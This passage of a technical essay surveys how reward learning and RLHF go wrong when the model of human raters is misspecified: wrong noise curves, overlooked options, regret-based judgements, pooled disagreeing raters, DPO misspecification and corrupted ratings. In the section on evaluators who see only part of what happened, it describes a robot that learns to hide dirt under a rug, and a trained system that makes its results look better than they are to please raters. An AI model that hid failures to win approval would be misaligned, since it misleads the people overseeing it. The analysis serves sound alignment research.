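The recipe stops working when people's comparisons follow a different curve. Suppose the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is the cumulative normal distribution of the difference in return, which is a natural assumption if many small errors add up in a person's judgement. Take three trajectories with returns of 0, 1 and 2. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.841, or log-odds of 1.67. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.977, or log-odds of 3.76. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 requires the log-odds for the difference of 2 to equal the sum of the log-odds for the two differences of 1, which is 3.34. No reward function therefore fits all three comparisons.

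This kind of conflict is normal for comparisons. A hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 99 free differences in return with which to fit them. By contrast, some reward function always fits a noisy policy in a single environment. f is not robust here under Skalse and Abate's definition, but only because the definition excludes data that f cannot produce. It does not determine how good the learned reward will be.

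That depends on the algorithm. Most methods use maximum likelihood, and the econometrician Halbert White studied what such methods do when the statistical model is wrong. With enough data, they converge to the best-fitting wrong model, which is the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the true probabilities. The average is taken over the data, so the answer can depend on which pairs people compare:

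- If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives returns of 0, 1.73 and 3.46. These are evenly spaced, like the true returns, so the learner ranks all policies correctly.
- If people compare only the worst trajectory with each of the others, the learner infers 0, 1.67 and 3.76. It now prefers a 46% chance of the best trajectory, and otherwise the worst, to the middle one for certain, which is a mistake.
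- Suppose people also compare a fourth trajectory, worth 2.1, but only with the one worth 1. The learner adds log-odds of 1.85 to 1.67 and gets 3.52. It therefore ranks this trajectory below the one worth 2.

In the last two cases, the learner fits the data perfectly because there is no extra pair that could be inconsistent with the others. The theorem applies again to this smaller set of comparisons and correctly classifies the model as not robust. When people compare all the pairs, the misfit is detectable in principle but easy to miss. For the pair with the widest gap, the best fit predicts a probability of 0.969 instead of 0.977, a difference that would reach two standard errors only after about 1,500 comparisons of that pair.

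None of these errors is large. In the second case, the STARC distance is only 0.03 if we treat the trajectories as three actions in a single state. A slightly wrong curve is probably a minor problem when people compare many different pairs, but the next three errors can be much worse.

### Options the person never considered

In a comparison, the learner knows both options because it showed them to the person. For most other feedback, it has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

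The off switch raises the same problem. Suppose the person from the earlier example is in the room only half the time. They then switch the machine off with probability 0.48 instead of 0.95. A learner that assumes they are always in the room infers that the plan is worth about 0.1 more than stopping, when it is worth 3 less, and more data would only strengthen this wrong conclusion.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 cells, where a machine has to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own set of options. The learner assumed a different set and used the Boltzmann formula to update its beliefs about two of the reward's three weights. Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets per grid for each type of error. They measured regret relative to a learner that knew the correct set, so negative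 regret means the error helped.

| Who had the truly best route as an option? | Learner's set compared with the person's | Mean regret | Typical effect on the learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Too small | 0.04 | Too high |
| Both | Too large | −0.04 | Too low |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 | Too high |
| Only the learner's set included it | Too large | 0.23 | Too low |
| Only the learner's set included it | Partly different | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

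The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the wrong set often made no difference to the machine's behaviour. The mean of 2.06 comes largely from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These happen when a person has only bad options and picks the least bad one. If the learner's set leaves out the even worse options and includes better ones, the person's choice looks like the worst available. The learner then infers the opposite of what the person wants, for example that they prefer a long route through lava.

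The first two rows are exactly symmetric when the person would make the same choice from either set, because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if both directions of error are equally likely. This result is reassuring only for random errors, and real errors are probably biased in one direction, since people overlook options more often than they discover ones that a designer forgot.

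A fifth grid shows how a realistic bias can do harm. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests an end point. A route that stayed away from the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large set of options to make the disastrous case less likely. The Boltzmann formula offers some support for this, because the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. A learner whose set is too large therefore still correctly infers the relative values of the options the person considered, and its only error is to undervalue those they overlooked. However, this requires a reward function flexible enough to give each option its own value.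 If the function has only a few weights, for features such as lava and time, an error about one route spreads to all the others. A larger set also does not help with the shopper, whose best option was one they never saw.

### People who judge decisions instead of rewards

Even when both options are on the screen, people may judge them by something other than the reward they contain. Knox and colleagues imagine two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

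They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Write V\*(s) for the value of the best action in state s. The advantage of an action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

An action's advantage is zero if it is the best action and negative otherwise. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, and the probability that the person prefers one clip to another is the logistic function of the difference in regret. When each step has a reward of −1, two clips of two steps each have the same total reward of −2. If one heads straight for the goal and the other directly away from it, their regrets are 0 and 4.

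To compare the two theories, Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge clips from a simulated delivery task. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward, running into a sheep subtracted 50, and ordinary moves subtracted a little. Regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward, and a learner that assumed preferences followed regret produced better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) mentions this result but adds that summed reward remains appealing because it makes learning simpler.

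Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when people judge by regret and the learner assumes summed reward. The learner then learns the advantage function and treats it as a reward function. They proved that this preserves the optimal policies. The recipe gives an even stronger result, because the advantage can also be written as

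A\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γ V\*(S') − V\*(s)]

This is the first step of the STARC calculation, in the form that is easier to estimate from samples, with an optimal policy as π, so it preserves the whole policy order. For Alice and her paper, the advantage is −0.2 for waiting on the first day, −2 for waiting on the last day and 0 for working on either day. With the advantage as the reward, working at once is worth 0, waiting and then working is worth −0.2, and missing the deadline is worth −2. These values are each 2 lower than the values under the true reward, which are 2, 1.8 and 0.

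In practice, the main danger is that comparisons leave the reward ambiguous. Learners usually compare clips of equal length, so adding the same number to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, and the comparisons cannot determine that number. This is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, but otherwise the number can determine whether the best policy is to finish. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step makes the reward 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. This ambiguity violates the condition that f must be adequate when it is correct, so it would be a problem even if people did judge by summed reward.

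Knox and colleagues measured the effect in 90 small grids with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared a machine that optimised the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from two facts: whether the best policy ends the episode, and whether the learned rewards around some loop back to the same state add up to more than zero. A machine that finds such a loop goes round it forever. Extending the clips past the end of an episode, with the reward for the extra steps fixed at zero, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

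Treating advantage as reward is also unsafe if the environment changes. Suppose taking the bus is worth 3 on average and walking is worth 1, so their advantages are 0 and −2. If the bus becomes late half the time, its value falls to 0 and walking becomes the better choice. A learner that knew the rewards for arriving on time and late could work this out, but one that had only the old advantages would still choose the bus.

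The opposite mistake, assuming regret when people judge by summed reward, is more dangerous. A machine that takes the action with the highest learned value would then choose based only on the next reward. In the earlier gym example, it would always go home, because exercising lowers reward by 16 now and raises it later.

Knox and colleagues point out that judging by regret requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder outside their own field. If people wrongly believe that the unreliable bus is still usually on time, they will rate taking it as the right decision. The learner will then infer that the bus is better than walking, although it is actually worse.

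### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about what the machine did. Suppose a cleaning robot can remove the dirt from a floor, leave it there or hide it under a rug. These outcomes are worth 2, 0 and −1 to the owner, who sees only a photograph of the floor. The photograph looks the same whether the robot removed the dirt or hid it. If the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean-looking floor hides dirt, they judge it to be worth

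0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

A learner that assumes the owner sees everything infers the same value, 1.7, for removing the dirt and for hiding it. The STARC distance between the learned reward and the true reward is 0.64. If hiding the dirt is even slightly quicker, a robot that optimises the learned reward will hide it, and the owner will get the worst outcome instead of the best.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues modelled human evaluators as Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs about what happened. They proved that, under certain conditions, the trained machine makes its results look better than they are or performs worse in order to make a good impression.

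Even a perfect model of what the owner sees and believes may not be enough for the learner. Values of 1, 0 and 8 for removing, leaving and hiding the dirt would lead to the same judgements, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 is also 1.7. Under those values, hiding the dirt would be best. The two reward functions are about 0.92 apart, so by the earlier limit no model can guarantee an error below 0.46 for this owner.

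Modelling the owner's beliefs becomes more useful if the owner occasionally looks under the rug. The learner can then infer from the owner's judgements that hiding dirt is worth −1. If it also knows about the 10% suspicion, it can work out from the figure of 1.7 that removing the dirt is worth 2. Lang and Forré develop this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) and look for ways to make it work without an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

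## What happens when the raters of a language model's answers are modelled wrongly?

Comparisons are also the main feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many methods treat each prompt as a separate state and each complete answer as an action. These methods have no future rewards to discount and no transition function to get wrong, which leaves the model of the raters as the remaining possible source of error.

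### From comparisons to a trained model

Let x be a prompt, y_w the answer a rater chose and y_l the one they rejected. The reward model R_h is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. Developers adjust it to maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the raters' choices, where σ is the logistic function:

Σ log σ( R_h(x, y_w) − R_h(x, y_l) )

Only differences between scores appear here, so a constant added to all the scores for a prompt makes no difference. In the second stage, developers train the language model's policy π to maximise

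E[ R_h(x, y) ] − λ D(π ‖ π_ref)

D is the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, the language model before this stage. It is the usual penalty, with weight λ, for moving too far from that model.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list the first stage's assumptions about raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has one true score, on a scale that all raters share. A rater perceives each answer's score plus a personal error and picks the answer that looks better. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, independently for each comparison.

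If these assumptions hold and the true scores vary smoothly with the features of an answer, Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network learns the scores up to a constant as the data grow. The network has to generalise a great deal, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, one public leaderboard has used 1.7 million comparisons to rank only 130 language models.

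### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters favour answer A by 3 points and the other 40% favour B by 10. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins this share of all comparisons:

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.57

The reward model fits this by scoring A 0.29 higher than B. If the true reward R\* is the average over raters, the STARC distance between R_h and R\* is 1, the maximum. Each rater fits the assumed model perfectly, but a mixture of such raters does not behave like one rater with average preferences.

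Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which greatly harms the few who need it.

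They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit, which (ignoring a small penalty on large scores) requires for each answer a that

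Σ_b σ( R_h(a) − R_h(b) ) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

The left-hand side is the number of wins that the scores predict, and it is larger for answers with higher scores. The answers with the most wins therefore have the highest scores.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to both B and C. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have come first.

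*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such cases as failures that RLHF inherits from voting theory, and argues that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the majority for each pair is then one person's vote, which may not match what most people prefer.

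Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking still matches average utility if hidden context adds an independent error to each answer's utility, with the same distribution for every answer (and some mild conditions on its shape). *AnyRank* (2026) shows that the ranking can be wrong when the spread differs. In its example, one system scores 1 on 30% of trials and 0 on the rest, a second scores 1 on 70% and 0 on the rest, and a third averages 0.85 with little variation. The second beats the third about 70% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second system above the third, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that ranking. An answer that pleases most people slightly but fails the rest badly can rank first for the same reason.

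No other way of processing the pooled comparisons solves the problem in general. In the example with two answers, B is better on average but A wins 57% of comparisons. A would win the same share if every rater favoured it by 0.29, in which case A would be better on average. The data are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result for raters who choose without noise. In the terms used earlier, the process g leaves harmful ambiguity, so no model f can be robust to it.

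The missing information is which judgements come from the same person. If every rater compared A and B twice, 95% of the divided raters would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% of the raters who all favour A slightly. A method that treats every judgement as independent discards this difference. It can also overestimate the amount of evidence. If 1,000 divided raters judge one pair each, A almost certainly wins most comparisons, as it does in the whole population, but if 10 such raters judge 100 pairs each, B has about a 37% chance of winning most of them.

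As before, choices alone cannot show whether someone has a strong preference or just chooses carefully. If the 40% favour B by only 1 but choose with β = 10, A is better on average, by 1.4. Average utility is also a debatable standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average does, which hurts the poorer students but can protect everyone else from a small group with extreme and dangerous preferences.

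They found that hidden context matters in real data. They used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and fitted separate reward models to each part and to the whole. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
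|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model fitted to both parts falls between the other two, which would probably happen under many voting rules. A separate simulation is better evidence for the Borda theorem because the researchers knew the true utilities. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average.

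### How much welfare can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by a ratio they call distortion. This is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the population that makes this ratio largest. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same β. These assumptions determine how utilities are compared between people.

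With one comparison per person and enough possible answers, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The proof uses a population for which the best answer is impossible to find. Let β be 5, and suppose 2.5% of people value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group's strong preference for a exactly balances the large group's weak preference against it, so every pair of answers splits the comparisons evenly. No one can tell from the comparisons which answer is a, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

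RLHF has a worse guarantee. If no penalty keeps the model near the reference model, it always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion in that case is at most the square of the expression above.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
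|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse because their choices contain less noise to learn from. When β, which measures the raters' reliability, is large, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum.

One method achieves the minimum exactly. Nash learning from human feedback does not fit scores at all. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. The proof that this works takes only a few steps. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy. Because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, Gölz and colleagues can bound the probability that π beats another policy π' by

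P(π beats π') − 1/2 ≤ β ( L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π') )

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Now let π be the Nash policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is at least zero, so U(π')/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above.

When a limit on the KL divergence keeps the model near the reference, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and 0.02% of people value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few people strongly prefer it. If the data contain at least 21,000 times as many comparisons of a with c as of a with b, b gets a higher fitted score than a. Suppose also that the reference model almost never produces c, and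 that the limit keeps c rare. Training then shifts the model from a to b, although b's average utility is 500 times lower than a's.

The example needs an extreme mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the model can give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, proved that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits the size of the scores. In a representative range of penalty weights, its distortion is of the order of βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can ensure a match by having raters compare answers from the reference model,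 but a match is not guaranteed when they reuse public datasets with answers from many models.

These bounds all apply to policies that treat everyone alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a system that has a user's group memberships and can tailor its answers to them. It gives an algorithm that needs only one comparison per person and proves that, as data accumulate, the algorithm meets the optimal distortion bound for every group on a given list at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning no loss.

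Brodkey and colleagues also tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The algorithm's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. In the earlier example, such a system could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, but only if it could infer each user's group from their data.

### When the noise curve is wrong

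Suppose instead that all raters share one scale, but their mistakes do not follow the logistic curve. If the probability of preferring one answer to another is any increasing function of the difference in their true scores, a better answer is more likely to beat each opponent than a worse answer is. It therefore has a higher Borda count, and by the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues the fitted scores rank all answers correctly. This again assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. When they do not, a wrong curve can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example where people compared a trajectory worth 2.1 with only one other.

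Sun and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is all one needs, because any increasing transformation of the true scores leads to the same best answer. That is true if the system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. It is not true of training with a KL penalty, where the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( R_h(x, y) / λ )

When training penalises KL divergence from the reference model, the gaps between scores affect how much probability each answer receives. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and their true scores are 2, 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, training on the true scores raises the average score from 1 to 1.58. If the learned scores are instead 2, 1.9 and 0, the ranking is still correct, but a model trained to the same KL divergence gives much of its probability to the second answer, and its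 average true score is only 1.47. Gaps also matter across prompts, because a model that can change only a limited amount should change most where the improvement is largest.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) describes exactly which errors are harmless in this setting. When the limit on the KL divergence is fixed, multiplying all scores by the same positive number or adding a constant to all the scores for any one prompt leaves the trained policy unchanged. These are the changes that preserve the policy order in the earlier analysis, in the form they take when the problem has a single step.

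Kallus also proposes methods that estimate the curve along with the policy. This is possible because differences in score add up, which is also why the logistic curve could not fit all three of the earlier comparisons that followed a cumulative normal curve. Kallus proves that, with enough data, these methods find the best policy without knowing the curve in advance. The proof assumes that the same curve applies to all raters and prompts, that the comparisons are varied enough, that the language model can represent the best policy, and that the optimiser finds the exact best fit.

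In simulations, Kallus made the curve increasingly flat in the middle, as if raters could not see small differences. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that assumes the logistic curve, got steadily worse as the curve flattened, while the methods that estimate the curve were affected much less. A small test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave similar results, but it used simulated raters and only four repetitions. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) also alternates between fitting scores and fitting the curve, and reports better predictions for football, baseball and tennis.

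A flexible curve does not solve the problem of disagreement. In the first example, B is better than A by 2.2 on average but loses 57% of comparisons. An increasing curve that gives equally good answers an even chance cannot make the better answer lose most comparisons, so a method that estimates the curve will still rank A above B.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

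R(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

A policy therefore implies a reward function. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and adjusts the language model to best predict the raters' choices. If the language model can represent every possible policy, this gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then training on it.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can imply only some reward functions. If the true one is not among them, DPO selects the available one that best predicts the comparisons. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. A single parameter θ sets the policy's probabilities for the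 answers in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so the model can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Predicting them requires the implied reward of the first to exceed that of the third by 1, which means θ = 1 when λ = 1. The probability of the second answer, which is the best, then falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. A correct reward model would have led to θ of about −1, a 66% probability of the best answer, and an average reward of 2.42.

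Gopalan and colleagues proved that this can happen even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the cause is a family of functions that is too narrow rather than a wrong model of the raters. The result depends heavily on which pairs the raters compare. If most comparisons were between the first two answers, DPO would move the model in the right direction.

The contrast with RLHF depends partly on the assumption that the reward model has learned the true scores. But a reward model is also a neural network of limited size, fitted to the same uneven comparisons, and can make the same kind of errors. It does have one advantage in the example, since it can score the second answer without having to lower its score for the first.

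The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each answer in the data. It allows only corrections that would not change the direction in which training on a reward model moves the policy. In the example, it can add the same amount to the rewards of the first two answers. Adding 1.5 to both lets the model fit all three comparisons with θ = −0.5, which raises the best answer's probability to 51%. The probability does not reach 66% because AuxDPO relies on an approximation for large λ, where the policy stays close to the reference.

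In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on general preference data and measured its accuracy on difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The larger gain does not establish that DPO's problem was the one in the theorem, because AuxDPO's extra adjustable numbers could have helped for other reasons.

DPO has another problem when each pair has only one label. The likelihood of that label keeps rising as the gap between the two implied rewards grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) deals with this by fitting an explicit reward model and then training the language model to match its scores.

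### Mistaken, dishonest and biased ratings

Random slips are the mildest kind of corruption. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, an answer that should win with probability p wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This probability still increases with the difference in scores, so the slips amount to an error in the assumed noise curve. If comparisons are evenly spread, the inferred ranking is still correct.

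Deliberate misreporting is more serious, and raters can gain from it under the Borda count. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, but A loses overall because B wins all its comparisons with C. If slightly more than a third of these raters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls below 60% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions one proposed defence, the Median-of-MLEs, which combines maximum likelihood estimates by taking a median. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain little by lying.

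Some recent guarantees allow an adversary to choose which labels to corrupt. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that acts in K episodes and receives one comparison after each. An adversary who sees the honest label can reverse it, up to C times in total. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that concern features it knows little about, since a false label would do the most damage there. If the goal is a high average return, the total regret over all episodes is, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, at most of the order of

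(d/κ) · (√K + C)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ is the smallest slope of the noise curve over the possible range of scores.

The average loss per episode therefore shrinks to zero if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the labels, such as 5%, the guaranteed bound on the average loss never falls below a fixed level. The constant can also be large, since 1/κ is about 150 for a logistic curve and score differences of up to 5. If the goal is to do well in the worst 10% of cases, the term for false labels becomes ten times larger, because the false labels may be concentrated in those cases.

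Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the noise curve is known, and that the learner has an upper limit on C. They prove the bound for a known environment and extend it to small unknown ones. In their simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced regret. Nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for a large language model with human raters.

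A bias that all raters share is harder to deal with than a limited number of false labels. Suppose a short answer is worth 2 and a long one 1, but raters are impressed by length and judge the long one to be worth 2.5. The Bradley-Terry model ranks the long answer first and fits the raters' choices perfectly, so checking how well it predicts ratings will not reveal the error. In the earlier notation, g = f ∘ t, where t adds 1.5 to the value of long answers, and this change is not harmless. An adversary would have to reverse about 35% of the labels to have the same effect, which is far too many for a bound like Ni and Lai's to be useful.

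Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the ratings. *RLHS* (2025) deals with raters who judge an answer by what they expect to happen next, even though the answer can influence that expectation. For example, a customer may give a shop's chatbot a good rating for saying that a laptop runs a certain program, and discover only after buying the laptop that it does not. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences of an answer before collecting the rating. In the experiments, models trained on this delayed feedback served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. However, errors in the simulation can bias the ratings again.

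## Can the model of the person be learned, or its errors tolerated?

Every guarantee so far depends on how the assumed model f differs from the process g behind the person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues found that better models tend to give better rewards, which is a reason to learn f from behaviour along with the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both, however much of it the learner sees.

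### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the person's policy π exactly, so further observation would add no information. The learner must still explain π with a behavioural model f (which they call a planner) and a reward function R such that f(R) = π. Any reward function satisfies this condition when paired with the model that returns π whatever the reward.

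Suppose that Alice has nine days for a task and does it on the ninth. We would probably say that she wants to finish it and is bad at starting. But the following explanations fit her behaviour just as well:

- Alice is perfectly rational. Each thing she does is worth 1 to her at the moment she does it, and anything else would be worth 0.
- Alice is perfectly anti-rational, so she always does what she likes least. Each thing she does is worth −1 to her, and anything else would be worth 0.
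- Alice is indifferent. Nothing is worth anything to her, and she would follow the same policy under any reward function.

The rational explanation is the deterministic version of the earlier log-probability reward.

A designer could exclude these three explanations by hand. It is harder to deal with the fact that every sensible explanation has a mirror image. For any model f, let −f be the model that treats each reward function as f treats its negative, so that (−f)(R) = f(−R). Then

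(−f)(−R) = f(R) = π

If f and R describe someone who wants to finish and tends to put things off, −f and −R describe someone who wants to miss the deadline but plans so badly that she meets it. The two people act alike in every environment, so watching Alice in several environments cannot show which one she is, though it can determine the reward when the model is known. As long as Alice cares about the outcome at all, the STARC distance between R and −R is 1, so any reward the learner chooses is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

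An assistant that can't tell R from −R can do little for the person. Suppose it must choose one of two drinks for someone whose rewards are either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Whichever drink it picks, the other could be better by 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method reduces it further. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this for machines that receive corrupted rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to IRL. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

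### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of something. They prove that the degenerate explanations above are close to the simplest possible.

Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A program that prints the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply f to R", to print the policy π. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does. Therefore

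K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The mirror image needs only two minus signs, and negating twice restores the original, so the complexities of (f, R) and (−f, −R) also differ by at most c.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but the theorem does not show this. They give three arguments for it. First, a true pair would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so the policy alone does not seem to determine the answer. Third, philosophers and economists have looked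 for a simple procedure for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments are much weaker than the theorem. The true pair may well be complex, but so is human behaviour, and the pair's complexity matters only if it exceeds that of the shortest description of the behaviour. If Alice's actions come from a goal and a flawed way of pursuing it, the shortest program that reproduces them may contain exactly those two parts. The true pair would then be about as simple as any, and the degenerate ones slightly longer. The same argument would also apply to physics. Any history of the universe fits a degenerate theory in which the universe starts out empty and the laws of nature list everything that happens afterwards, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

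*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, points out that theories with identical predictions work equally well for prediction. A physicist may therefore never need to choose between them, but an assistant does need to choose between R and −R, because they call for opposite kinds of help.

I don't think the point about short programs is a good reply to the mirror image, because the mirror image of a short pair is also short.

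Two minus signs do add length to a program. If a prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But the theorem doesn't establish which of the two pairs needs the extra bits, and that depends on the programming language.

There may also be no true reward function and planner to find, since a brain need not contain the two as separate parts. A good theory of the brain may have many parts that are neither. Someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct, as with a person who wants to exercise but loses the desire on reaching the gym.

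### Which assumptions break the tie?

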